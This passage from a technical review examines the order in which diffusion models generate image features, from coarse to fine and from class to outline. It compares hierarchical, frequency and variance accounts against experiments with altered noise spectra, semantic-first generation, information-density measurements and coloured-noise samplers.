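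At the bottom level, by contrast, there is no abrupt change. A symbol with a probability of 0.25 is still about eight times as likely as chance, which means many of the original symbols reappear even in a sample that belongs to a new class. This reproduces the crossing curves from ImageNet. Local evidence can be enough to preserve a small part, while the class depends on many parts being recognizable at the same time.

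The transition occurs only if the grammar has enough redundancy. When symbols are grouped in pairs, the fraction f of allowed combinations must be below about one half. Above that, the symbols provide too little information about their neighbours to correct errors, and in a deep hierarchy even slight noise makes the class unrecoverable.

### Changes that come in blocks

If a hidden part such as a head changes, everything that belongs to it should change together. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) use this idea to predict how the length of the blocks that change together depends on the noise level in the Random Hierarchy Model. Light noise alters isolated symbols. Near the class transition, changes high in the tree alter long blocks of symbols, and the typical block length grows without limit as the tree gets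 deeper. With still more noise, the blocks become shorter again.

The researchers looked for the same peak in photographs. They divided each picture into a 7 × 7 grid, described every patch with CLIP, and measured how much each description changed in a forward-backward experiment. Using 344 photographs with 128 runs each, they calculated how strongly the changes in different patches were correlated. The correlation was greatest when the noising was 60 to 70 per cent complete, at that model's class transition. In a language model that fills in masked words, changes were correlated over seven or eight tokens (words or pieces of words) when about 60 per cent of the text was masked, and over shorter distances when more or less was masked.

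For comparison, Sclocchi and colleagues took Gaussian random fields with a power-law spectrum like that of photographs but no hierarchy. In these fields, the distance over which changes go together has no peak in the middle. It keeps growing until the image is pure noise, because increasing noise hides larger and larger waves. The frequency and variance accounts, in their Gaussian form, therefore do not predict the peak that appears in photographs. However, the Gaussian test used the values of the field itself, while the test on photographs used CLIP's descriptions, which already reflect objects and their parts.

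### Measuring a decision in bits

Forward-backward experiments need a classifier and many runs. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks how uncertain the class is, given the noisy image. For two equally likely classes, this uncertainty, or entropy, is 1 bit in pure noise, 0.47 bits once one class has a probability of 90 per cent, and 0 when the class is certain. The noise level at which entropy falls fastest marks the transition.

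They estimate the probabilities from the diffusion model itself. At each step they compare how well the network predicts the next, cleaner state with and without the class label, and they add up the evidence over the run. Errors in the network's predictions at some noise levels can distort the estimate.

The timesteps at which a diffusion model determines image content vary by class. In EDM2-XS, a model trained on ImageNet, most classes have a single peak in a common range of intermediate noise. Among the exceptions, "tiger shark" becomes distinct at higher noise levels and over a wider range, and "paintbrush" at much lower ones.

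With Stable Diffusion 1.5, Handke and colleagues compared the prompt "A wooden chair" with versions that each added one attribute. Blue walls and a black-and-white style were decided early, at high noise, followed by a window and then a cat. This order fits the frequency account well, since wall colour is a broad feature and a cat in a room is a small one. That account may also explain why car colour was decided relatively late in Li and Chen's experiment, because a car fills less of the picture than its background.

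Handke and colleagues also show that how sudden a transition looks depends on how time is measured. For two clusters on the clock u, the transition takes up a smaller share of the run as the number of dimensions grows, because u_S increases while the width stays the same. In their other example, a process that adds noise without shrinking the image and measures time by the strength of the noise, the transition does not narrow relative to the time at which it happens. They leave open whether this matters in practice. Both processes pass through the same SNRs, and in both, the choice between two clusters goes from 60 to 97 per cent agreement over roughly the same SNR range, a factor of about 16. It is therefore fair to call the change in class sudden compared with the slow change in small features, but this does not mean that the choice happens at a single step.

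### Frequency and meaning

Sclocchi and colleagues call their description complementary to the frequency account. A power spectrum describes the geometry of pixels, whereas their hierarchy describes objects and parts.

A rough calculation supports them. If the ImageNet model used the linear schedule, its class transition at the midpoint occurred at an SNR of about 0.085. By the earlier estimate for 256 × 256 images, waves of up to about 13 cycles are still detectable at that level, which corresponds to features about 10 pixels wide. The ears and paws of an animal that fills the frame are larger than that, so the frequency account can explain why they survive. It doesn't explain why the animal's identity should disappear first. Identity has no size in pixels, and it may depend on fine distinctions between several parts, as it does for a wolf and a large dog.

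The conflict is therefore with the looser idea that a model settles whatever is most general or most important before anything smaller. A model can settle large shapes before small ones and still, in the same run, settle some parts before the whole.

### The order of learning is a different order

The order described above applies to a single run of a finished model. During training, a model can learn in the opposite order. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Favero finds that diffusion models learn local features before global ones. One plausible reason is that local patterns recur many times in every image, while each image gives only one example of how a whole scene fits together. A partly trained model could therefore produce convincing fur on an animal with too many legs, even though each of its runs still begins with broad shapes.

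In Wang and Pehlevan's analysis, variance governs the speed of learning, so a model would usually learn broad patterns first instead. The two results concern different things, since a pattern of light and dark can be broad and easy to learn without containing any rule about how parts combine. Neither result is evidence about denoising steps, because what a model has not yet learned early in training is different from what noise still hides early in a run.

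## The view that the order is a choice made in the noising process

All three accounts so far assume white noise. Falck and colleagues reasoned that if the order comes from combining this noise with the falling spectrum of images, different noise should give a different order. They trained models on other kinds of noise to test this.

### Giving every frequency the same SNR

Let N(f) be the power of the noise at frequency f. The SNR at that frequency is then

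$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(f) = \frac{\alpha(t)^2\,P(f)}{\sigma(t)^2\,N(f)}$$

White noise has N(f) = 1, so the SNR falls with frequency just as the image's power does. If the noise instead has the same spectrum as the images, N(f) = P(f), every frequency has an SNR of α²/σ². Falck and colleagues call this forward process EqualSNR. Its noise looks like soft blotches of many sizes instead of fine grain.

The second alternative, FlippedSNR, reverses the usual order. Frequencies are ranked from lowest to highest, and each gets the SNR that the frequency at the opposite position in the ranking would have under white noise. This requires N(f) = P(f)/P(f′), where f′ is the opposite frequency.

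Take the earlier example of an image with power 10,000/f², and suppose that 10 and 100 cycles are at opposite positions in the list. On the linear path at t = 0.9, the formula gives:

| Forward process | Noise power, 10 cycles | Noise power, 100 cycles | SNR, 10 cycles | SNR, 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.012 |
| EqualSNR | 100 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| FlippedSNR | 100 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 1.23 |

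EqualSNR also changes the training loss. The network still receives pixels and predicts the clean image, but the loss divides the error at each frequency by the standard deviation of the images at that frequency. Errors in faint detail therefore count for much more than in an ordinary pixel loss. Any difference between the two models' images could come from the loss as well as from the noise.

The trained models followed the order set by their forward processes. On CIFAR-10, the standard model generated low frequencies first and completed the high ones only at the very end, while the EqualSNR model generated all frequencies at the same rate. Both models used the same kind of network and the same images, so this is strong evidence that the usual frequency order comes from the forward process.

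The experiment tracked frequencies, not objects, so it does not show whether an EqualSNR model still determines the kind of animal before its markings. EqualSNR also equalises the SNR only of individual waves. Falck and colleagues prove that equal SNR in every direction, including joint patterns such as the turn of a head, requires noise with the full covariance of the data. In Wang and Vastola's Gaussian solution, such noise would make all features emerge together. Sudden choices between classes would still be possible.

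### The reversed order that failed to train

Falck and colleagues could not train a FlippedSNR model to generate acceptable images. They tried linear and cosine schedules, schedules that changed the SNR directly, several starting and final SNRs, and runs of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. They regard the failure as partial evidence that generating fine detail first is difficult or inefficient, but say they cannot prove it is impossible.

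The failure may also be due to the network, and a different one might do better. Their models use a U-Net, which repeatedly shrinks its input by averaging neighbouring pixels. Under white noise, this averaging discards the high frequencies, where noise hides the image. Under FlippedSNR, those frequencies carry the usable signal early in generation. The noise is also very uneven. In the example above, its power is 10,000 times higher at 10 cycles than at 100, so the network has to find a faint pattern beneath large, smooth blotches of noise.

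### Why white noise could harm fine detail

Falck and colleagues argue that white noise corrupts high frequencies faster as well as earlier. In any single step, though, the log-SNR of every wave falls by the same amount, because the waves' SNRs differ only by the constant factor P(f). The size of that fall varies from step to step. Under the cosine schedule, a wave with a power of 1 takes about 610 of 1,000 steps to go from an SNR of 10 to an SNR of 0.1. A wave with a thousandth of that power takes about 57 steps, because it makes the same change near t = 0, where the schedule's log-SNR changes quickly.

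Such large jumps are a problem for samplers that add fresh noise, because these samplers draw each new state from a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian is a good approximation if the forward process added little noise in that step relative to the spread of the data, but it can be a bad one otherwise.

Falck and colleagues illustrate this with data that lie very close to either −1 or +1. Suppose one forward step adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 and the result is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, there is about a 56 per cent chance that the previous value was near +1 and about a 44 per cent chance that it was near −1. No single Gaussian describes this distribution well. One centred between the two values would often produce numbers near zero, which never occur in the data.

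To check real images, they estimated the true reverse distribution for one low and one high frequency of CIFAR-10 at the cleanest step. They measured its distance from a Gaussian with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

| Forward process | Low frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.00031 | 0.018 |
| EqualSNR | 0.00010 | 0.00013 |

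The divergence is 58 times larger at the high frequency than at the low one under white noise, but nearly equal at the two frequencies under EqualSNR. Falck and colleagues describe even the largest value as small, but suggest that the errors build up over many steps.

They did not measure that build-up. Their models also generated images with a deterministic sampler. They say a similar property holds for such samplers, but the divergences do not test that claim. The argument plausibly explains why fine detail would be poor, but whether it is poor has to be checked in the images.

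### Telling generated images from real ones

Falck and colleagues used a deliberately simple detector for their main test of fine detail. For each image, they took the highest 5, 15 or 25 per cent of frequencies and fitted a curve to their strengths, with one parameter for the curve's height and another for how steeply it falls. A classifier then had to separate real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones using only those two parameters.

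The classifier was right 62 to 65 per cent of the time on images from the standard model and about 52 per cent of the time on EqualSNR images. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In repeat tests on 100 separate batches of 500 real and 500 generated images, the classifier beat chance at the 5 per cent significance level in at least 99 batches for the standard model and in 10 to 16 for EqualSNR. At low frequencies, its accuracy was close to chance for both models.

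The standard model's high frequencies are therefore measurably wrong, even after 1,000 sampling steps. It is unclear whether the noise or the loss is responsible. The EqualSNR loss gives high frequencies much more weight, which could improve their spectrum under any forward process. Training a white-noise model with the same weighting would separate the two explanations.

A second experiment used artificial images with 46 to 50 white pixels scattered over a black 32 × 32 square. Falck and colleagues intended these images to represent fields such as astronomy, where small details matter most. EqualSNR generated the right number of white pixels on average, while the standard model generated too many.

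This result may depend mostly on the images' overall brightness rather than on high frequencies. Single dots in random positions have the same variance at every frequency except zero, which represents overall brightness, so EqualSNR noise for these images is almost white. Overall brightness depends only on the number of dots. If all counts from 46 to 50 are equally common, its variance is less than a twentieth of the variance at any other frequency. White noise therefore obscures differences in brightness early, while EqualSNR preserves them for longer by adding less noise at frequency zero. The experiment supports the idea that white noise quickly obscures features that vary little, but the feature here is the coarsest one an image can have.

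### Does removing the order make images worse?

Falck and colleagues report that EqualSNR performs on a par with standard diffusion on ordinary image collections. To make the comparison fair, they chose a schedule for one process and adjusted the other until the SNR, averaged over all frequencies, was the same at every timestep. They did this in both directions, which gives two pairs of models for each dataset. The table shows their FID scores (lower is better):

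| Images | Schedule chosen for | Standard, 50 steps | EqualSNR, 50 steps | Standard, 1,000 steps | EqualSNR, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Standard | 18.63 | 16.00 | 17.70 | 15.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | EqualSNR | 16.64 | 15.44 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | Standard | 10.10 | 9.45 | 8.62 | 8.56 |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | EqualSNR | 12.65 | 12.99 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
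| LSUN Church, 128 × 128 | Standard | 29.36 | 19.42 | 23.22 | 19.80 |
| LSUN Church, 128 × 128 | EqualSNR | 40.31 | 27.13 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

Few of these pairs are equal. At 1,000 steps, the standard model does better in one CelebA pair, 6.59 to 10.37, and the two models tie in the other. On LSUN Church, EqualSNR does better in one pair, 19.80 to 23.22, and the standard model does better in the other by almost 4 points. The schedule matters as much as the noise. When each process uses its better schedule, the two are nearly equal on CIFAR-10 and LSUN Church, and the standard model is ahead on CelebA.

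The results also depend on which software computes FID. At 1,000 steps, the standard model scores better in two of the six pairs in the table, but in four of the six with a second implementation. EqualSNR's advantage with few steps is more consistent. At 50 steps, it scores better in five of the six pairs in the table and in all six with the second implementation.

Removing the frequency order does not ruin the images, so diffusion can work without it. The evidence that nothing is lost is weaker, because the images got worse on CelebA, though not consistently on other datasets. The CelebA result also weakens the earlier objection to Dieleman's perceptual explanation. All these models are U-Nets working on pixels, and the largest images are 128 × 128, far smaller than those of current image generators.

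### Making the order stronger or weaker

EqualSNR removes the frequency order completely, but a forward process can also keep part of it. Gerdes, Welling and Cheng (2024), in *GUD*, give each component of the image its own noise schedule. In one version, the components are the principal directions of the data, and the SNRs of any two of them are related by

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_1}{\mathrm{SNR}_2} = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\right)^{a}$$

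Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances, and a sets the strength of the order. Standard diffusion has a = 1. At a = 0 there is no order, and at large a the model generates components one at a time, as a language model generates words. If one feature has 100 times the variance of another, its SNR is 6 times higher at a = 0.4, 100 times higher at a = 1 and about 1,600 times higher at a = 1.6.

Gerdes and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a varying at random between 0.4 and 1.6, and found that standard diffusion (a = 1) was close to the best setting. This seems to favour the usual order, but the evidence is limited because FID was still falling when they stopped training and they did not test a = 0. Also, a = 1 is the middle of the training range, where a network trained on the whole range might do best anyway.

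Their framework also allows orders unrelated to coarse and fine detail. In one experiment, the model denoised microscope images of tissue column by column, with the left side ahead of the right. By repeatedly adding noisy columns on the right, they made it produce long strips, although it had trained only on square images.

Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models through Frequency-Based Noise Control*, used a simpler method. They split the noise into a low-frequency and a high-frequency band and varied the balance between them. Equal weights of 0.5 give ordinary white noise. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make the ratio of noise power between the two bands 81 times what it is in white noise.

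They tried nine settings on five datasets and report that unequal weights helped on three, though the differences are mostly small. White noise was best on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best alternatives gave a modest gain on paintings, but were within the margin of error of white noise on CelebA and a collection of sketches. The most extreme settings were much worse on every dataset.

In another experiment, Jiralerspong and colleagues corrupted MNIST digits with noise in a single frequency band, then trained a model on them using a forward process that added no noise in that band. In all eight bands they tried, the model's output was closer to the clean digits than a standard model's was. They argue that this happens because a denoiser only has to learn what the forward process destroys. A forward process can therefore affect which features a model learns, as well as the order in which it generates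 them.

### Matching the noise to the images to save steps

Mao and Li (2026), in *Flicker-DDPM*, make a stronger case against white noise. They argue that a standard sampler wastes steps turning a flat spectrum into a sloping one, and that noise with the right slope would avoid this. To produce such noise, they correlate nearby pixels, using the average spectrum of the training images to set the strength of the correlation. The method is close to EqualSNR, but it fits a simple curve to the spectrum instead of matching every frequency separately. They acknowledge that this curve underweights fine texture.

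In the CIFAR-10 runs, the matched noise changed the order much as EqualSNR did. All frequencies approached their final power together, whereas in the standard white-noise model the high frequencies stayed near their starting power until late in the run. With 150 steps, the matched-noise model reached an FID of 12.24 (lower is better), compared with 25.36 for the standard model, which reached 13.02 with 500 steps.

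The gap at 150 steps may have another cause. Mao and Li describe a linear schedule that raises the variance of the added noise from 0.0001 to 0.028 per step. If those limits apply whatever the number of steps, about 12 per cent of the image's power is left at the end of a 150-step forward process. The lowest frequencies, which have about ten times the power of the white noise, would still have an SNR above 1. Lin and colleagues found this flaw in common schedules. It makes the white-noise model start generating from a state that did not occur in training. The flaw matters less with matched noise, because its low frequencies already have about the right power.

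At 500 steps, almost none of the image is left, and the advantage shrinks, with scores of 11.96 against 13.02. Both scores come from only 10,000 generated images. The speed-up is consistent with EqualSNR's good results at 50 steps, but its size is uncertain.

### Generating meaning before pixels

Other researchers want an order as clear as the usual one, but based on meaning instead of frequency. They add a second description of the image, taken from a network such as DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled photographs and whose activations describe objects and their parts. The diffusion model generates this description together with the image, using a separate noise level for each, and discards the description at the end.

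*Semantics Lead the Way* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) starts denoising the description before the image, with an offset of 0.3 on the timestep scale. The description moves from t = 1 to 0.7 while the image's latents remain pure noise. Both then advance together until the description is finished, and the image goes from t = 0.3 to 0 alone. The method takes larger steps to cover the longer path, so the total number of steps stays the same.

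On 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures, their model had an FID of 5.24 when it denoised the description and the image in sync, which improved to 3.03 with the head start. Adding the same head start to ReDi, an earlier method that also generates both together, improved its FID from 5.33 to 4.41. With guidance and longer training, the largest version of their model reached an FID of 1.04.

Baade, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Forcing*, test the order even more directly. They trained a network on every combination of noise levels for the pixels and the description, so that they could change the order during sampling without retraining. They did this for three kinds of second description: DINOv2 features, features from a similar network called Data2Vec2, and a 64 × 64 copy of the picture. The FID scores, from 10,000 images each, were:

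| Second description | Pixels far ahead | Both at the same SNR | Description ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features | 55.35 | 24.39 | 18.65 |
| Data2Vec2 features | 55.19 | 27.69 | 23.61 |
| 64 × 64 copy | 44.51 | 44.57 | 42.35 |

In the last row, generating a small copy of the picture first hardly helps, even though the copy contains the picture's coarse structure. One likely reason is that with white noise, the noisy pixels already reveal coarse structure early, so the copy adds little. The DINOv2 features contain information about objects that the pixels reveal only later.

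The comparison shows that a description of the objects is a valuable guide for generating the rest of the picture. If the pixels come first, the description comes too late to guide them, and it can be computed from the finished picture anyway. The poor scores in the first column therefore do not mean that a pixels-first order does active harm.

Baade and colleagues also compared their method with REPA, which trains a diffusion network's activations to resemble DINOv2's without changing the order of generation. After 80 passes through the training images, and without guidance, a standard pixel model had an FID of 25.18, the same model with REPA had 18.60, and Latent Forcing had 9.76. Access to DINOv2 therefore does not explain the whole gain. With guidance, the three scores were much closer, at 5.64, 4.57 and 4.18.

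The two teams disagree about how far ahead the description should be. Pan and colleagues found that finishing it before starting the image was worse than a head start of 0.3. They attribute this to a mismatch between training, which uses accurate descriptions, and generation, which uses the model's own imperfect ones. Baade and colleagues got their best results by finishing the description first. They had seen a similar problem, with FID rising from 13.97 to 16.47 as training continued. When they added a little noise to the description during training, FID instead fell from 13.48 to 10.93 over the same period. The best head start therefore seems to depend on how well the model can generate images from imperfect descriptions.

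Neither method removes the usual frequency order. Baade and colleagues still add white noise to the pixels so, under the frequency account, large shapes should still appear in the pixels before texture. But the model has much more information about the picture's content when the first shapes appear. *SeFi-Image* (2026) applies the three-phase schedule of Pan and colleagues to a text-to-image model, and *Learning When to Denoise* (2026) treats the choice of such schedules as an optimisation problem.

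## Whether trained models follow the order in pixels, latent spaces and sound

The four accounts disagree about why trained models generate coarse features first, but all assume that they do. Much of the evidence for this comes from looking at pictures or from theory about noise and data. In 2026, several teams measured the order one feature or one frequency band at a time. The evidence for the order is strong for frequencies in pixels and weaker for objects, and there are reasons to expect a different order for raw sound.

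### How much a hint helps at each noise level

Giving a denoiser the label "dog" for a picture of a dog reduces its errors a lot when the noise is heavy, because the network can output an average dog instead of an average photograph. The label becomes useless once the noise is light enough for the dog to be visible.

*Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (Jia-Shu Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a measurement called feature information density. (Jia-Shu Pan is not the Pan of *Semantics Lead the Way*.) Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio α²/σ². Let m(s) be the smallest average squared error any denoiser can reach at that ratio, and m_Y(s) the smallest such error for a denoiser that also knows a feature Y, such as the class.

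A theorem that Guo, Shamai and Verdú published in 2005 links these errors to information. As s rises, the noisy image gains information about the clean image at a rate of m(s)/2. Among images with the same Y, the rate is m_Y(s)/2. The difference is the rate at which the noisy image gains information about Y itself:

$$D_Y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\,m(s) - m_Y(s)\,\big]$$

Pan and colleagues plot s·D_Y(s), the information gained about the feature per unit of log-SNR. The area under this curve is the total information that images carry about the feature. The curve peaks at the noise level where this information grows fastest.

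The earlier dataset of two one-pixel images, −1 and +1, shows why the curve has a peak. A denoiser told which image it has makes no error, so m_Y is zero and the density D_Y is half the ordinary error. At s = 0.01 the ordinary error is 0.99 and s·D_Y is 0.005. At s = 1 the error is 0.45 and s·D_Y is 0.22. At s = 10 the error is almost zero and s·D_Y falls to 0.01. The total area is one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely images.

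Nobody can compute the smallest possible error for real photographs, so Pan and colleagues train one network that receives the feature and another that doesn't, and subtract their losses. Both losses are large and nearly equal, so small errors in either can badly distort the difference. When they fitted a smooth curve to each loss and subtracted the curves, they got an impossible result of about −100,000 nats of information (a nat is 1.44 bits). Fitting a curve to the difference instead solved the problem.

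### Why the features form a chain

The information in different features overlaps. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of horses and cars, and an object's outline takes four bits to describe. One of those bits is shared with the class, because the outline is enough to tell a horse from a car. Measuring the class and the outline separately therefore gives one bit plus four, or five in total, although together they contain only four.

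Pan and colleagues avoid this by adding features one at a time. They compare a network given none of the features with one given the class, then compare that one with a network given the class and the outline, and so on. They credit each feature only with the information it adds, which in the example is one bit for the class and three for the outline.

The result, however, depends on the order of the chain. If the outline comes first, it gets all four bits, leaving none for the class.

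### Frequency bands on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the first test of the frequency order, Pan and colleagues split each handwritten digit in MNIST into 17 frequency bands. When they gave the network one band at a time, the bands' curves overlapped heavily. When they added the bands in order from coarse to fine, the curves separated into a clear sequence. The low bands peaked at high noise, early in generation, and the high bands peaked later.

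The two methods would give the same curves if the bands were independent, as they are in a Gaussian model that treats every position alike. The curves differ, which means that knowing the fine detail of a digit also helps a network predict its broad shape. The frequency account leaves out this link when it is applied to each wave separately.

CIFAR-10 photographs, in 12 bands, showed the same steady progression. The fitted curve for the sixth band peaks at about t = 0.46, and that for the eleventh at about t = 0.15, slightly beyond the range that the fit could use. (A continuous quantity known exactly contains infinite information, so the networks received each band with a little noise added. Removing that noise hardly changed most of the measured curves, but it made the extrapolated peak of the eleventh band meaningless.)

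This is good evidence that the order is real and not just an impression from looking at blurry pictures. But the method favours a coarse-to-fine result, because a chain that starts with the coarsest band assigns to that band everything it shares with the finer ones. Pan and colleagues also trained networks on the reverse chain, but they present the forward sequence.

### Class, outline and edges on ImageNet

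Frequency bands contain little information about objects, so Pan and colleagues built a second chain from three features of ImageNet photographs: the class label, a mask showing which pixels belong to the object, and a map of the edges inside that mask. They made the masks with a segmentation program and kept the 485 classes in which it succeeded on at least 95 per cent of the images.

They measured the chain in four representations of the same 256 × 256 pictures:

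| Representation | What the diffusion model generates | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The picture itself | 196,608 |
| SDVAE | Stable Diffusion's latents, made for accurate reconstruction | 4,096 |
| VAVAE | Latents trained to agree with a network that recognises image content | 8,192 |
| RAE | The features of DINOv2, the network trained on unlabelled photographs | 196,608 |

In pixel space, the mask curve peaks at higher noise than the class curve, and the mask also contributes more information. A pixel model can therefore largely determine an object's position and shape before its class is clear. This is consistent with Sclocchi and colleagues' pictures, in which a leopard kept its eyes and ears as it became a wolf.

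Masks would be expected to contain more information than labels, because a label for one of 485 classes contains at most 8.9 bits and an outline can easily contain more. The position of the peak is more interesting.

In VAVAE, the class peaks before the mask, but the mask and edge curves overlap. Only RAE gives the sequence class, mask, edges. For that representation, Pan and colleagues repeated the measurement with a smaller network at several points in training, and with the mask ahead of the class in the chain. The table gives the log-SNR at each peak (lower means noisier, and so earlier in generation):

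| Network | First in the chain | Class | Mask | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 20 epochs | Class | −5.00 | −3.50 | −2.00 |
| Small, 40 epochs | Class | −3.75 | −2.75 | −1.50 |
| Small, 60 and 80 epochs | Class | −3.75 | −2.75 | −1.75 |
| Large | Class | −3.75 | −2.75 | −1.75 |
| Large | Mask | −4.00 | −3.25 | −1.75 |

With natural logarithms, the large network's peaks at −3.75, −2.75 and −1.75 correspond to about t = 0.87, 0.80 and 0.71 on the flow-matching path. The class still comes first when the mask is placed first in the chain, so the order in RAE isn't an artifact of how the chain is arranged. Pan and colleagues ran this check only on RAE, though it would be most useful in pixel space, where the result is more surprising.

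Even in RAE, the features form at overlapping noise levels. Neighbouring peaks are one unit of log-SNR apart, a factor of 2.7 in SNR, but a choice between just two clusters takes a factor of about 16 to go from 60 to 97 per cent agreement between restarts. The class must therefore still be settling when the outline begins to form.

The variance account may explain the differences between representations. DINOv2's features respond strongly to the kind of object in a picture, so the class probably accounts for much more of the variance in these features than in pixels, and should emerge sooner. If so, whether the class emerges before the outline depends on which representation the model denoises.

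### How far to trust small differences in error

In pixel space, the validation error was 0.0540 with the class, 0.0518 with the mask added and 0.0516 with the edges added too. Pan and colleagues also tried feeding the mask and edges into the network in a different way. This change alone lowered the error at the edge stage by 0.0003, about as much as adding the edges had.

The effect in RAE was larger. With the older method, the best error was 0.2831 whether or not the network received the edges. With the newer one, it was 0.2738 without them and 0.2711 with them. So how much the edges appeared to help depended on the method. Pan and colleagues also report that starting from a pretrained network and training from scratch can lead to different conclusions, and they ran each chain with only one random seed.

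These errors are averages over noise levels, and the position of a peak may vary less than the amount of information under it, as the agreement between the small and large RAE networks suggests. The mask-before-class result for pixels should count as a promising first measurement.

### A clean order and fast training

The same four representations also differ in how quickly a diffusion model learns to use them. Pan and colleagues trained the same architecture on each for 200 passes through the data, with the same sampler and no class labels. They chose the learning rate and noise settings separately for each representation, using a smaller model. The best FID scores (lower is better) were:

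| Representation | Best FID | Order of the peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 78.51 | Mask before class |
| SDVAE | 30.83 | Not a clean class, mask, edges sequence |
| VAVAE | 21.16 | Class first, mask and edges overlapping |
| RAE | 8.39 | Class, mask, edges |

Representations with a cleaner semantic order trained faster. Pan and colleagues explicitly warn against a causal reading, though the gains that Baade and colleagues got by generating DINOv2 features before pixels make one more appealing. There are only four cases, and the representations differ in many other ways. RAE, for instance, starts from another network's features, which already encode a great deal about objects. That information could produce both the clean order and the fast training without either causing the other.

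The number of values per image doesn't explain the ranking, because RAE latents and raw pixels have exactly the same number and are at opposite ends of the table.

### Progress during actual runs

Feature information density describes noisy versions of real images. A sampler has to work with its own intermediate states, which may contain errors. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* measures those states directly. As described earlier, the low bands of the endpoint estimate match the finished image early in its runs, and the high bands only at the end. If X_0(f) is a band of the finished image and X̂_0(f,t) is the same band of the estimate, the progress index is

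$$1 - \frac{\big|X_0(f) - \hat{X}_0(f,t)\big|^2}{\big|X_0(f)\big|^2}$$

with negative values set to zero.

The index rises quickly because it squares the error. At a feature's emergence point in the Gaussian solution, the estimate is still 29 per cent short of the final amount. Squaring that shortfall gives 0.09, so the index is already 0.91, although half of the feature's variance is undecided. A high index shows that the estimate resembles this run's result, but it is much weaker evidence that the result can no longer change.

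On the linear path, a noisy training image contains a fraction 1 − t of the clean image at every frequency. In the low bands, the index is far above 1 − t, and Davidson, Issachar and Benaim, who wrote the paper, take this as a sign that the sampler's states differ greatly from those seen in training. This conclusion is harder to accept, because 1 − t describes the noisy state, while the index describes the endpoint estimate. In the earlier example of an image with power 10,000/f², a wave of 10 cycles has an SNR of 1.23 at t = 0.9. A perfect Gaussian model would score 0.93 on the index, against a "target" of 0.1, even though its noisy states would match the training distribution exactly.

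Their practical idea does not depend on that argument. Random samplers add white noise even to bands that are nearly finished. The new sampler gives each band noise in proportion to how unfinished it is, and keeps the total constant. If two equally large bands have progress 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets 0.2 times the usual noise variance and the second gets 1.8 times. No retraining is needed. On ImageNet at 256 × 256, without guidance, the FID scores were:

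| Model | Works on | No added noise | White noise | Coloured noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 | Latents | 14.39 | 8.26 | 6.27 |
| JiT-H/16 | Pixels | 12.41 | 11.88 | 8.31 |
| JiT-B/16 | Pixels | 32.39 | 36.24 | 26.69 |

The gains are much smaller with guidance, which most people use in practice. SiT-XL/2 went from 2.06 to 1.98 and JiT-H/16 from 2.08 to 2.03. On the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev, a score that predicts human preference rose from 0.990 to 1.012.

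Shuffling the noise schedule in time or using one fixed noise colour throughout gave worse images than the full method, which suggests that it matters when each band gets noise. But some of these altered versions still beat white noise, so part of the gain doesn't depend on the right timing. The settings also soften the schedule considerably. For JiT-H/16, a finished band still gets 87 per cent of the noise variance of an unstarted one without guidance, and 96 per cent with guidance. When JiT-H/16 took 100 steps instead of 50, most of its advantage from coloured noise disappeared, with white noise reaching 8.95 and coloured noise 8.57.

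### Band by band in FLUX.1-dev

The largest models in this group of studies were examined in work on speeding up generation. Rajabi, Karaimer and colleagues (2026), in *SpecKCast*, skip most of the network calls in a run and forecast the missing outputs from earlier ones. To see what they had to forecast, they recorded all 50 outputs from full runs of FLUX.1-dev and split each into seven frequency bands. The outputs are velocities in latent space, on a grid of 128 × 128 cells for a 1024 × 1024 picture.

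The lowest band changed most in the first step and then settled. A middle band changed over more steps, and the highest band changed most after step 40. The pattern held across 12 prompts. Qwen-Image, another text-to-image model, behaved similarly, except that its highest band also changed briefly at the start.

The Gaussian solution predicts this kind of pattern. On the flow-matching path, the velocity along a direction with variance λ goes from z at the start to −√λ·z at the end, where z is the component of the starting noise along that direction. For a variance of 100, 90 per cent of this change in velocity has happened by t = 0.8, whereas for a variance of 0.01, 90 per cent still remains at t = 0.2.

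Rajabi and colleagues call their plots qualitative evidence. Each plot shows only the two main directions of change within a band and has its own scale, so the plots show when each band moves but not how far it moves relative to the others.

Their forecasting results are a stronger test. The method gives each band its own clock, which runs fastest when the band is expected to change most. If s is the band's SNR, the clock reads

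$$\frac{s^{1/2}}{1+s^{1/2}}$$

before a rescaling that gives all bands the same start and end. Without the square roots, this would be the Wiener filter's s/(1+s). The roots spread the change over a wider range of noise. The clock is thus a direct application of the frequency account, with the power of each band measured once from 12 sample runs.

With 14 network calls instead of 50, the method made images 3.4 times faster. Rajabi and colleagues compared them with the full 50-call images from the same starting noise, using PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy in decibels:

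| Version | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Separate bands, each with its own clock | 24.28 |
| No separation into bands | 21.19 |
| Separate bands, all on the log-SNR clock | 21.03 |
| Separate bands, all on the step number | 19.54 |

A 3-decibel difference in PSNR is a factor of two in squared error, so assuming that each band changes around its own SNR of 1 roughly halved the error compared with timing all bands by the same log-SNR. That improvement would be unlikely if the theory of timing were wrong. PSNR mostly reflects the low frequencies, which hold most of the power, so the result is less informative about the finest detail.

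### Frequencies in latent space

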